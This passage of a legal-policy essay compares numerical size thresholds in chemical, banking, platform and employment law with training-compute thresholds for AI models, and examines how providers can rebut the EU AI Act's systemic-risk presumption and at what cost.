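The lower European threshold for chlorine is nearly nine times the EPA's, so even a well-understood hazard doesn't determine a particular number. Hooker's complaint that nobody had justified 10^25 or 10^26 over any other figure therefore applies to chemical law too. The complaint is weaker there because regulators can calculate what an extra tonne would do. The EPA has operators assume that all the chlorine in their largest vessel escapes within ten minutes, then calculate how far the gas would travel before thinning to a set concentration.

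If that calculation shows the gas would reach no homes, schools or other public places, the site qualifies for much lighter duties, provided it has had no accident that hurt people off-site in the past five years and has coordinated with local emergency services. Seveso III gives individual sites no such option. The Commission only assesses whether a listed substance is in practice incapable of causing a major accident and, if so, proposes removing it from the directive.

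The quantity of a chemical on a site has little bearing on how likely a leak is. The directive requires the same safety report for a site with well-kept valves as for one with rusty valves. The owner of the well-kept site may resent the expense, but can hardly call the requirement an accusation of carelessness, since 25 tonnes of chlorine are just as poisonous however well the owner looks after them.

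### A bank's assets

A large bank's failure would hurt more people than a small bank's, even if the large bank were better run. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made every bank holding company with at least $50 billion in assets follow stricter rules on capital, liquidity and planning for failure. In 2018, Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion, but let the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, apply stricter rules to banks above $100 billion.

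Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022 and collapsed the following March. Fearing runs on other banks, the government protected all of its depositors, including those with balances above the deposit insurance limit. The Federal Reserve's review, led by Michael Barr, put much of the blame on the bank's managers but also found that looser rules for banks of that size had impeded supervision. The higher threshold had spared many banks an unnecessary burden, but it had also opened the way to looser rules for Silicon Valley Bank, whose failure turned out to matter a great deal. In 2019, the Federal Reserve had used its discretion over banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets to apply only a reduced set of the stricter rules to most of them.

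Dodd-Frank treats other financial companies case by case. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary, can place one under the Federal Reserve's supervision if its distress could threaten the country's financial stability. The council first screened for companies with at least $50 billion in assets and one other warning sign, such as $20 billion in debt, and then studied each of those companies individually.

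The council designated the insurer MetLife in December 2014, and MetLife sued. In *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Judge Rosemary Collyer rescinded the designation. The council had promised in its guidance to assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress, but it had assumed that MetLife was in distress and asked what would follow. It had also refused to consider what designation would cost the company. The government dropped its appeal in January 2018.

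The two halves of the statute show that the evidence a rule needs depends on its form. A bank above $50 billion could not argue that it was safe, because Congress had already decided whom to cover. MetLife was far larger than most of those banks, but the council had to make a finding about MetLife itself, and a court could review that finding. A regulator needs evidence about a particular company to declare it dangerous, while a legislature that requires all companies above a certain size to hold more capital mostly needs evidence about large companies in general.

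### A website's users

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. These platforms must assess each year whether their services contribute to systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal products, reduce those risks, and pay for an independent audit. The reasoning is that a defect does more harm when more people are exposed to it.

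Zalando, a German online fashion retailer, challenged its designation. It had reported more than 83 million monthly users, but it sold many of the goods itself, and under the act only the part of its website used by outside sellers counted as a platform. Zalando estimated from those sellers' share of sales that about 31 million people had seen their offers. In *Zalando v Commission* (2025), the EU's General Court upheld the designation. Because Zalando couldn't tell which of its 83 million users had seen the offers, the Commission could count them all.

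The act lets a platform dispute its user count, but not the presumption that a platform of that size poses systemic risks. Amazon challenged that presumption, arguing that online marketplaces don't pose such risks. The General Court rejected the challenge in November 2025, holding that the legislature could reasonably think that very large marketplaces do, partly because they can expose so many people to illegal goods. Neither company won an exemption by being unlike the social networks that had prompted most of the public concern. European courts evidently accept a rule covering some companies that pose little risk when the duty is mainly to study and manage one's own risks.

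### An employer's staff

Some laws use size to decide who can afford to comply. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act, which forbids discrimination at work, covers only employers with at least 15 employees. In *Clackamas Gastroenterology v. Wells* (2003), a case about a similar limit in disability law, the Supreme Court said such limits help small firms enter a market and compete.

*Arbaugh v. Y & H Corp.* (2006) shows how little an employer's headcount has to do with blame. Jenifer Arbaugh, a waitress in New Orleans, sued the restaurant for sexual harassment by one of its owners, and a jury awarded her $40,000. The company then objected for the first time that it had fewer than 15 employees. The Supreme Court let the verdict stand because the objection came too late. If the company had raised it in time and been right, Arbaugh would have lost her federal claim, even though the harassment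 would have been just as wrong.

The $500 million revenue tier in California's and Illinois's AI laws is a threshold of this kind, and it doesn't imply that a startup's models are safer.

### The Digital Markets Act

The Digital Markets Act, also from 2022, is the closest legal parallel to the European compute threshold. It presumes that a company meeting its numerical thresholds is a "gatekeeper", meaning that other businesses depend on its services to reach customers. The company can rebut this presumption with "sufficiently substantiated arguments", a phrase the AI Act repeats. A gatekeeper must not, for example, rank its own products above its rivals' in search results, and must let users uninstall most preinstalled apps.

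The Digital Markets Act presumes that a company meets each of the three requirements for being a gatekeeper if it reaches certain numerical thresholds, though the requirements themselves are not numerical. The General Court (2024) set this out in its judgment on ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok.

| Requirement | Numbers from which the act presumes it |
|---|---|
| A significant impact on the EU's internal market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last year; the same service in at least three member states |
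| A service that is an important gateway between businesses and customers | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU |
| An entrenched and durable position | Those user numbers in each of the last three years |

A company that reaches the thresholds has two months to notify the Commission. Under Article 3(5), it may attach arguments that its service "exceptionally" doesn't meet the underlying requirements. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, the Commission can accept the arguments, reject them and designate the company, or open a market investigation to examine them further. It may reject them without an investigation if they do not "manifestly call into question" the presumptions.

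ByteDance argued that raising doubts should be enough to trigger an investigation. The General Court disagreed, holding that a company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumptions are open to question. This standard is demanding, but it does not require a company to disprove the presumptions conclusively. The court also held that the Commission could not dismiss an argument merely because the company had not quantified it.

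Under the act's recitals, the Commission should discard claims that a company's practices make markets more efficient, however good the evidence. This makes designation as a gatekeeper look less like an accusation, since the company's conduct isn't in question, but it also means that a company can't escape designation by showing that it treats its customers well.

### The services that escaped

At least ten services that met the thresholds have avoided designation.

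| Services | Companies | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail, Outlook.com, Samsung's browser | Alphabet, Microsoft, Samsung | Arguments accepted outright, September 2023 |
| iMessage, Bing, Edge, Microsoft Advertising | Apple, Microsoft | Market investigation, February 2024 |
| X Ads, TikTok Ads | X, ByteDance | Arguments accepted outright, May 2024 |
| X's social network | X | Market investigation, October 2024 |

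Wolters Kluwer observes that every company whose rebuttal the Commission investigated avoided designation for the service concerned. That may be partly because the Commission investigated only the strongest arguments. Still, it suggests that getting an investigation is the decisive step, which is why ByteDance fought over the standard for opening one.

Most of these services belonged to companies that remained gatekeepers for something else. Apple, for example, avoided gatekeeper duties for iMessage but not for its App Store. Only Samsung and X ended the process with no gatekeeper duties. These cases therefore show that companies can rebut a presumption about a minor service, but they provide much less evidence about whether a company can use rebuttal to avoid the act entirely.

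One successful argument concerned Edge, Microsoft's web browser. The Commission decided not to designate Edge, and Opera, a rival, sued to overturn that decision. Designation would have given Windows users a screen offering a choice of browsers, according to PPC Land's *Opera loses Edge gatekeeper case* (2026). The General Court ruled against Opera in September 2026. According to the summary in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-357/24* (2026), the Commission could rely on how little people used Edge compared with other browsers. It could also consider that Edge runs on Blink, a browser engine that limits Microsoft's control over its own product. Edge comes installed on Windows computers, but that had not been enough to make it an important gateway.

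The thresholds are based on absolute user numbers, and Microsoft rebutted the presumption by showing that Edge was relatively small. The ruling also allowed Opera to bring the case. Outsiders who would be harmed by a mistaken exemption can therefore contest it, which is a useful safeguard when the only other parties are a regulator and the company it regulates.

### Why ByteDance lost

ByteDance notified the Commission on July 3, 2023, and the Commission designated it about two months later. TikTok had 125 million users in the EU in 2022, nearly three times the threshold. ByteDance didn't dispute the numbers, but argued that none of the three presumptions drawn from them was true of TikTok.

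ByteDance's EU turnover was below €7.5 billion, and it passed the financial test only because of its market value, which it said came mainly from business in China. The General Court replied that the company could use value generated in China to strengthen its position in Europe. ByteDance had to prove that cultural or regulatory barriers prevented this, and it hadn't. The court also found that the Commission was legally wrong to call low EU turnover irrelevant, since combined with other evidence it might show that a company has little presence in Europe. The error didn't affect the result because ByteDance's other evidence had failed.

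ByteDance argued that TikTok was not an important gateway because many of its users also used other platforms, it was smaller than Facebook and Instagram, and it had no family of connected services like Meta's. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1077/23* (2024) answers mainly that TikTok had quickly reached half the size of Facebook and of Instagram, and that young users in particular spent more time on it than on other social networks. The overlap in users also proved little because, as Wolters Kluwer recounts, the court expected many people to have joined Facebook and Instagram before TikTok arrived and to have kept using them afterward.

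Finally, ByteDance argued that it was a challenger with an insecure position because Meta and Alphabet had copied TikTok's short-video format with Reels and Shorts. The court agreed that TikTok had been a challenger in 2018, but found that it had since strengthened its position despite the imitations.

ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, and Reuters' *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court* (2026) describes the May 12, 2026, hearing as the court's first on a gatekeeper designation. According to Courthouse News, ByteDance's lawyers said that a law meant for entrenched companies was catching fast-growing challengers, and the Commission replied that the law was supposed to act before such companies became untouchable.

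On October 15, Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the court, recommended dismissing the appeal. The court had asked Biondi to address only some of ByteDance's arguments, and his opinion doesn't bind the judges, who have yet to rule. Schrepel (2026) explains in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* that Biondi would keep the "high degree of plausibility" standard but would require the Commission to investigate before rejecting a company's arguments that meet it.

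ByteDance's procedural complaints are stronger than its claim to be small, because putting the burden of proof on a company is easier to defend if the company knows what it has to disprove. A company has to put its whole case into its notification, before it knows what the Commission will find doubtful, and it can't add new rebuttal evidence in court. The Commission sent ByteDance its preliminary views but left out its view that ByteDance did have a family of connected services. Wolters Kluwer reports that the General Court acknowledged the omission but upheld the designation because the Commission's other reasons were sufficient.

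### Staying under the number

A threshold gives a company a reason to stop growing just below it. In France, many labor laws begin to apply at 50 employees, including those that require companies to set up a works council and share profits with staff. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found far more of them just below 50 employees than just above. They estimated that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labor. They put the loss at 3.4% of GDP given how slowly French wages adjust, and at 1.3% if wages were fully flexible.

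The loss estimates depend on the economic model, but the cluster of firms below 50 employees is visible in the data. Some of this clustering may come from firms underreporting their headcount rather than limiting hiring. In an earlier study of French thresholds, Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010) found a much larger jump in tax records, where firms state their own headcount, than in social security records. A firm that has 52 employees but reports 49 avoids the duties without losing any output. This does less harm to the economy than limiting hiring, but it is worse for the workers the rules should protect.

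A platform can fall below a size threshold by changing its product, as a case involving Meta shows. On July 31, 2023, shortly before the Commission designated Facebook Marketplace, Meta limited the number of listings each user could post. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-1078/23* (2026), the change eliminated the criterion the Commission had used to identify business users. The Commission still designated Marketplace, relying on figures from the previous three years. The General Court annulled that part of the decision in June 2026 because the Commission should have analyzed the change's implications.

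The annulment made little practical difference. Agence Europe's *European Commission expects “limited” impact following cancellation of Meta’s designation* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said Marketplace had been off the list since April 2025, when it no longer had enough business users. Meta may have had ordinary commercial reasons for the limit. The act forbids companies from splitting a service to evade the thresholds, but regulators will often struggle to tell evasion from a normal business decision.

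Companies can also dispute what to count. In the same case, Meta argued that people who also used Facebook should not count as Messenger users, and lost. Apple argued that its App Store was five separate stores for different devices, only one of which was large enough to qualify. It lost its challenge to the designation in July 2026, according to iClarified's *Apple Loses Challenge to EU Digital Markets Act Gatekeeper Rules* (2026). There is a similar dispute over whether a model's compute total should include compute spent on synthetic data.

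Whether avoiding a threshold is a problem depends on how closely the number tracks the danger. After the attacks of September 2001, the Blue Plains sewage plant in Washington, D.C., replaced its chlorine gas with liquid bleach. A plant that did the same to escape a chlorine threshold would still make its neighbors safer, but a French firm that stops at 49 employees doesn't make anyone safer. For a developer that stops at 9.9 × 10^25 operations, the effect depends on the model it builds. If it settles for a weaker model, the threshold has reduced the risk a little, but if it reaches the same capability with better algorithms, the public faces the same danger with less oversight. Too few developers publish their training compute to show whether this is already happening.

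Brief growth does not trigger the French rules or the European platform rules. Since a 2019 reform, many French duties apply only after a firm has exceeded the threshold for five years in a row, and the Digital Markets Act presumes an entrenched position only after three years. An AI developer can cross a compute threshold with a single training run. Applying duties that quickly makes sense if one model could cause a catastrophe, but it gives a growing company less time to prepare.

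### Whether any of these laws treats size as fault

In *United States v. United States Steel* (1920), the government asked the Supreme Court to break up a company that made about half the country's steel. The Court refused, writing that "the law does not make mere size an offence". The EU's Court of Justice similarly held in *Michelin v Commission* (1983) that finding a company dominant in its market is "not in itself a recrimination", but gives the company a special responsibility not to let its conduct impair competition.

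None of the laws in this section treats size as fault. They impose duties or, in Title VII's case, excuse small firms from them, and penalties follow only if someone breaks a duty. A bill that Senator Philip Hart introduced in 1972 went much further. It would have presumed monopoly power when four or fewer companies made half the sales in an industry, or when a company earned more than 15% after tax for five years running. The company could then have faced a breakup without having done anything wrong, which is why supporters called this approach "no-fault". The bill never passed. Opponents could fairly object to the remedy as too severe for a blameless company.

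The Digital Markets Act comes closer than the other laws to tying culpability to size. Schrepel contrasts it with ordinary EU competition law, under which the authority must prove an infringement, and argues that the act produces the same outcomes with less evidence. A gatekeeper can be liable for a listed practice, such as favoring its own products, without proof that it harmed competition in that case, even though the same practice would be lawful for a smaller rival.

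This is a substantial change, but a gatekeeper still breaks the law only by engaging in one of the listed practices. Similarly, a bridge's weight limit can make it illegal for a truck driver to cross but not a cyclist, and people don't generally see the limit as a condemnation of trucks. Schrepel's argument does show that a legislature can make wrongdoing much easier to prove by attaching a detailed list of prohibitions to a numerical threshold. A compute threshold would deserve the same suspicion if lawmakers used it to let plaintiffs win lawsuits without proving harm or carelessness.

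### What training compute most resembles

Compute is a poor measure of reach, because a developer can train an enormous model and never release it. The AI Act measures reach separately, presuming a high impact on the market when a model has at least 10,000 registered business users. Compute roughly indicates who can afford compliance, but revenue is a better guide. Compute is more like a bank's assets, since both indicate how bad a failure could be rather than how likely it is. But a bank's assets measure its actual business, and regulators can trace who would lose money if it failed, whereas they can't tell from the number of operations in a training run who might be hurt.

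The closest match to an AI model's scale is a quantity of hazardous material. Both are physical totals that the operator chooses and can calculate before any accident, and both concern something that might escape or be stolen. Neither measures how careful the operator is.

The comparison between compute thresholds and chemical thresholds fails mainly because chemists know what a tonne of chlorine does to people. Making chlorine more efficiently doesn't make each tonne more poisonous, but a better algorithm can produce a more capable model with the same number of operations. A FLOP count therefore doesn't determine what a model can do, or even whether its abilities are dangerous.

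Chemical law also sets different threshold quantities for different hazards. Seveso III's lower threshold is 0.3 tonnes for phosgene, a gas once used as a chemical weapon, and 2,500 tonnes for petroleum products such as gasoline. A single 10-tonne limit would cover ordinary filling stations but miss a factory holding 9 tonnes of phosgene. A single compute threshold for all general-purpose models has the same defect, though probably a milder one, because these models differ less from one another than gasoline does from phosgene.

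A better comparison is REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, which sets duties by quantity before anyone knows how toxic a substance is. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year generally has to register it and supply safety data. The required data increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes, though the company can skip some tests if it justifies doing so. Tonnage triggers the investigation, and the results help determine what restrictions follow. A duty to test models above a compute threshold works the same way. But tonnage is a guide to how much of a substance people might encounter, while compute is a guide to how capable a model might be, regardless of who encounters it.

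## How a compute presumption can be rebutted, and whether that makes it fair

In the EU, a developer whose model crosses the compute threshold can argue that the model does not belong in the "systemic risk" class. California, New York and Illinois do not allow this. If the worst thing about a compute threshold is that a harmless company cannot contest it, the European rule should be much fairer than the American ones. How much fairer depends on what the developer has to prove and how much that costs.

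### What a presumption does

If a landlord proves that she mailed her tenant a correctly addressed and stamped notice, American courts presume that the tenant received it. Lawyers have disagreed for more than a century about what should happen to that presumption if the tenant testifies that the notice never came.

James Bradley Thayer, a Harvard law professor, argued in 1898 that a presumption shifts only the burden of production, meaning that the other side must produce some evidence. Once the tenant has testified that the notice never came, the presumption disappears, and the landlord has to persuade the court in the ordinary way. The mailing still helps her, since most letters arrive. Edmund Morgan, a later Harvard professor, thought this made presumptions too weak, because testimony that nobody believed could destroy one. He would have shifted the burden of persuasion as well, requiring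 the tenant to convince the court that the notice never came, so that the tenant would lose if the evidence was evenly balanced.

The proposed Federal Rules of Evidence included Morgan's version, but Congress rejected it in 1975. Under Rule 301, the party facing a presumption in a federal civil case must produce evidence to rebut it, but the burden of persuasion does not shift unless a statute provides otherwise.

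The choice matters most when the evidence is mixed. If some test scores suggest that an AI model trails the leaders and others suggest that it has caught up, Thayer's rule would require the regulator to prove that the model is advanced, while under Morgan's rule the developer would lose because it would have the burden of proof.

### How far courts let presumptions go

In *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976), coal companies challenged a law that compensated miners with black lung disease. The law presumed that mining had caused the disease if the miner had worked in the mines for at least ten years, but the employer could rebut this. The companies called the ten-year figure arbitrary. The US Supreme Court upheld the presumption because it found a rational connection between the fact proved and the fact presumed, and it left the exact number to Congress.

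Training compute would easily pass this test. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025) mentions reasonable concerns about whether compute is a sufficient, or even necessary, criterion for estimating a model's risk. But compute can be rationally connected to risk without being either, just as ten years in a mine is rationally connected to black lung disease without being sufficient or necessary for it.

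The same law conclusively presumed that miners with the most severe form of the disease were totally disabled. The Court saw this as simply a rule about who received benefits. The American compute thresholds work the same way, since the statutes don't make danger a condition of coverage. That probably settles the constitutional question, but a critic can still argue that danger should be a condition.

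American courts are stricter when a presumption helps to convict someone. In *Leary v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court struck down a presumption that people who possessed marijuana knew it had been illegally imported, because the proved fact must make the presumed fact more likely than not. If only 25% of the models above a threshold were dangerous, a law that convicted developers by presuming danger from compute would fail this test.

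The European Court of Human Rights took a more flexible approach in *Salabiaku v France* (1988). Amosi Salabiaku went to a Paris airport to collect a parcel of food from Zaire and left with a locked trunk containing 10 kilograms of cannabis. Two days later, another parcel addressed to him arrived in Brussels, containing only food. A French court acquitted him of importing drugs but convicted him of smuggling, because customs law presumed that anyone possessing smuggled goods was guilty. The European court accepted the conviction. It held that states must keep such presumptions within "reasonable limits" that reflect what is at stake and preserve the rights of the defense, and it found that the French courts had examined the evidence and been willing to consider an excuse.

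In Canada, defendants charged with some offenses must prove that they took care. In *R v Sault Ste Marie* (1978), a city had hired a company to dispose of its garbage, and the dump polluted a creek. The Supreme Court of Canada held that for offenses of this kind, the prosecution must prove the prohibited act, here the pollution, and the defendant can then avoid conviction by proving that it took all reasonable care. (Canadian lawyers call this strict liability, but unlike strict liability in tort, it excuses careful defendants.) The court noted that the defendant usually knows best what it did to prevent the harm.

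*R v Wholesale Travel* (1991) extended this to a travel company that had advertised vacations at "wholesale prices" and faced a charge that carried up to five years in prison. By five votes to four, the court left the company with the burden of persuasion. Justice Cory reasoned that people who choose to enter a regulated business accept its conditions. Chief Justice Lamer would have required the company only to produce enough evidence to raise a reasonable doubt, which is close to Thayer's position.

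A developer that contests its classification under the EU's AI Act risks much less than a conviction, so courts that tolerate these reversed burdens are unlikely to object to the European presumption in principle. The presumption could matter more when the Commission imposes a fine. If a provider never contested its classification and negligently skipped the required risk assessment, but its model was harmless, a fine would depend partly on a presumed fact. In *Menarini v Italy* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights treated a €6 million competition fine as criminal for the purposes of the right to a fair trial. By that standard, the provider should be able to present evidence about its model at this stage too, but the AI Act doesn't make clear whether it can.

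### Contesting a classification

Before starting its main training run, a provider must estimate how much compute it will use, according to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission. The notification must give the estimate to two significant digits and explain how the provider reached it. A provider with a lower estimate must keep monitoring its compute use, including in any later training.

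The *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes that the duty to notify arise when a developer commits resources to a training run. That would give the regulator more time but leave the developer with even less evidence to offer about its model.

Article 52 lets the provider argue in its notification that the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its "specific characteristics". Under the guidelines, the provider can argue either that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, meaning that it doesn't match the most advanced models, or that it has them but still poses no systemic risk.

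For the first argument, the provider should submit benchmark results. If the model doesn't exist yet, the provider can submit forecasts, for example by extrapolating from smaller training runs. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, number of parameters, training data and methods, expected use of tools and anything else that affects its capabilities. The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a provider whose model used 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP has an easier case than one whose model used 10^26.

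The provider gets something like a hearing before the Commission can reject its arguments. The Commission must send the provider a draft decision, let it respond and give it access to the Commission's file. The final decision must include reasons, and the provider can challenge it in the EU's courts.

It is unclear how convincing the arguments must be. The guidelines say that the provider bears the "burden of adducing evidence", which resembles Thayer's rule. They also say that the arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, a phrase from the Digital Markets Act that the General Court has read as requiring a high degree of plausibility. Article 52, in the European Commission's text, provides for rejecting the arguments when they are not sufficiently substantiated and the provider "was not able to demonstrate" the absence of systemic risk, which resembles Morgan's rule.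 If the evidence is evenly balanced, the provider will probably lose.

The provider must also comply with the extra duties while the Commission considers its arguments, and Article 52 sets no deadline for a decision. If the Commission accepts the arguments, those duties end when it informs the provider, which must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

Under the guidelines, safeguards are generally not a ground for exemption, because a model with mitigations still poses systemic risks, which the provider must keep assessing and mitigating. This is sensible, because a provider that escaped its duties by adding safeguards could then remove them or stop checking that they work.

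A safeguard may be hard to distinguish from a characteristic of the model. One developer might train its model to refuse questions about dangerous viruses, while another might remove virology from the training data so that its model never learns the subject. The refusals are plainly a mitigation. But the guidelines list data curation among the facts relevant to a model's capabilities, so the second developer could argue that its model lacks a dangerous ability. It would still have to explain why a model otherwise as capable as the leading ones posed no other systemic risk.

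When the Commission designates a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, it has to justify the decision without relying on a presumption. The provider can ask for reassessment after six months if new reasons have arisen. If that request is unsuccessful, the provider can ask again six months later.

Article 52 gives this right only to providers of designated models. A provider that fails to rebut the presumption has no equivalent right when other companies' models overtake its own. The European Commission partly fills this gap in its FAQ by saying that its decision may set conditions for a future reassessment.

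### The lack of public cases

No provider is publicly known to have contested a classification, and the Commission does not appear to have published the required list of systemic-risk models by early December 2026.

The Commission must have some kind of working list. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that on August 24 the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal information requests to providers of general-purpose models, with additional questions for those whose models have systemic risk.

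The lack of known challenges is weak evidence that providers accept their classifications. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers submit notifications and supporting arguments through a confidential file-transfer system. Providers with models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office also prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", so it may have settled some disagreements privately.

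Private settlements are convenient for the companies involved, but other startups can't learn from them which arguments work. The Commission could publish summaries of its decisions, with trade secrets removed, to create a public record like the one under the Digital Markets Act.

### A wastefully trained model

Suppose a startup trains a general-purpose model with 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Because of poor data and badly chosen settings, the model performs no better than a competently trained one that used 1.3 × 10^24. At Foley & Lardner's rough estimate of $100 million for 10^26 operations, the startup has spent $13 million on a model that should have cost $1.3 million.

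The startup had to notify the European Commission before it knew that 90% of its training run would be wasted, so its forecasts probably described an ordinary model of that size. The best evidence comes only after the run ends, but the Commission says it may consider information that becomes available after the notification.

The startup then has to show how far behind its model is. The following illustrative scores assume that the leading model used 5 × 10^26 operations and scores 90% on a broad test, and that each tenfold reduction in compute lowers the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79, as Mertens and colleagues estimated.

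| Model | Training compute | Performs like a competent run of | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^26 | 90% |
| Competent rival just over the threshold | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 72% |
| The startup's model | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 54% |

One low score would not be enough, because a company can deliberately get a low score by testing badly. The startup should show that the model also does poorly with good prompts, useful tools and extra time to reason. It should also include tests in areas such as hacking, where a model might do better than its average score. If all the results are low, the Commission should accept the startup's arguments.

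But the competent rival also has a strong case, since 72% is far below 90%. If most models just above 10^25 can show that they trail the leaders, an exception meant for unusual models will cover ordinary ones. Raising the threshold would help all of these providers without making each prepare a case. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

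Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the experts who supported revising the threshold and adding a rebuttal mechanism. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that the Commission still had not committed to an update by April 2026, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months.

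If the startup rebuts the presumption, it loses the "systemic risk" label and the duties that come with it.

| Duty | Classified as systemic risk | After a successful rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate the model, including adversarial testing | Yes | No |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Yes | No |
| Track and report serious incidents | Yes | No |
| Protect the model and its hardware from attack | Yes | No |
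| Keep technical documentation and inform companies that build on the model | Yes | Yes, unless the model is open-source |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | Yes, unless the model is open-source |
| Follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes |

There are no public figures for the cost of a rebuttal, so suppose that evaluating the model and assessing its risks would cost $6 million, and that security, incident reporting and the other duties would cost $4 million over the model's life. The $10 million total is more than three-quarters of the price of the training run. If the Commission immediately accepts benchmark results that cost $500,000 to produce, the startup saves $9.5 million. If the Commission wants to see the full $6 million evaluation first, the startup has to carry out the most expensive part of the duties to prove that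 they don't apply to it, and a successful rebuttal saves only the remaining $4 million.

A long wait has a similar effect. If the startup has completed the evaluation and half of the other work by the time the Commission accepts its arguments, it has spent $8 million plus $500,000 on the rebuttal, and saves only $1.5 million. The right to rebut is worth much more if the Commission accepts inexpensive evidence and decides quickly.

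### Proving that a capability is absent

Early drafts of California's SB 1047 used a different test. A developer could claim a "limited duty exemption" if it could give reasonable assurance that its model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included making it much easier to create weapons that could cause mass casualties, or to carry out a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. The developer had to allow for a margin of safety and for the possibility that someone would modify the model after training.

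Before training began, a developer could claim the exemption if it expected the model to perform no better than one that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities. It did not need a regulator's approval, but it had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. If it made an honest mistake, it could stay in compliance by reporting the error within 30 days of discovering it and shutting the model down until it met the bill's other requirements.

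Without the shortcut, the developer would have had to prove a negative. If a model fails at a harmful task in 300 independent attempts, a tester can be about 95% confident that its success rate under those conditions is below 1%. But an attacker may use better prompts or tools, or fine-tune the model, and the tester can infer little from the 300 failures about how the model would perform then. Proving a negative is especially hard for open-weight models, because the developer would have to anticipate years of improvements in other people's techniques.

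The European test is easier to meet because the provider only has to show that its model is less capable than the leading ones. Scores for those models are often public, and the provider can run many of the same evaluations itself.

The disadvantage is that a model can trail the leaders and still be dangerous. Suppose the best models of 2026 can guide a novice through making a pathogen. A model released in 2028 with the same ability might be far behind the frontier, and its provider could argue that it lacks high-impact capabilities. The guidelines leave room for this argument because they treat "most advanced" as a moving standard. The Commission could try to designate the model, but it would have to find that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Californian test was much harder to pass, but it addressed the danger that concerned lawmakers.

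### Who should bear the doubt

The usual reason for placing the burden on developers is that they hold the evidence. The startup knows what data it used, has the records of its training run and can test the model whenever it likes. The Commission starts with a single number, which the startup itself calculated. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarizes an open letter which points out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers say about themselves. The letter calls on the EU to develop the capacity to check claims about compute use and evaluation results.

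A provider's control of the evidence is a good reason to make it produce that evidence, but not to rule against it when the evidence is inconclusive. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and test models itself, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Once the Commission has the same evidence as the provider, control of the evidence no longer explains why doubts should count against the provider. A better explanation is that wrongly exempting a dangerous model would do far more damage than wrongly covering a harmless one.

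Suppose again that 10 of the 40 models above a threshold are dangerous, and that a $6 million test prevents half of the $1 billion in harm expected from each dangerous model. A rebuttal procedure exempts 20 of the 30 harmless models but also mistakenly exempts 1 of the 10 dangerous ones. Providers save $126 million on 21 tests, while expected harm to the public rises by $500 million. With these figures, the procedure reduces total costs only if the regulator mistakenly exempts fewer than about 2.4% of the dangerous models. That is a strong reason to resolve doubts against the provider, at least when the provider only has to test the model.

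Allowing rebuttal can also cast suspicion on the developers that remain covered. After the exemptions, 19 models remain covered and 9 of them are dangerous, so the dangerous share has risen from 25% to 47%. Under a rule with no exceptions, coverage shows only that a developer used a lot of compute, but when developers can clear themselves, those still covered start to look as if they tried and failed. A hospital or an insurer might draw that conclusion about a startup that never filed because it couldn't afford the lawyers. This makes the European presumption closer to an accusation than the American scope rules are.

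### What rebuttal does for the four complaints

Rebuttal helps most with the complaint that thresholds cover harmless developers, because a provider can escape the presumption by showing that its model is weak. But some harmless developers will have capable models, and others will find it cheaper to comply than to prepare a case. The second group will include many small companies, since large developers can reuse their lawyers, testing staff and earlier submissions.

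The chance to rebut the presumption does almost nothing for developers who object to being held responsible for other people's acts. A provider that offers its model only to vetted hospitals has made misuse less likely, but the Commission would presumably call the vetting a mitigation and disregard it.

Rebuttal also only partly addresses the objection that the burden comes before the evidence. The provider can present evidence, but it must notify the Commission before training and comply while the Commission decides. Suspending the most burdensome duties until there is a model to test would address the objection better. The provider could still be required to secure the model during training, because it could be stolen before the Commission decides.

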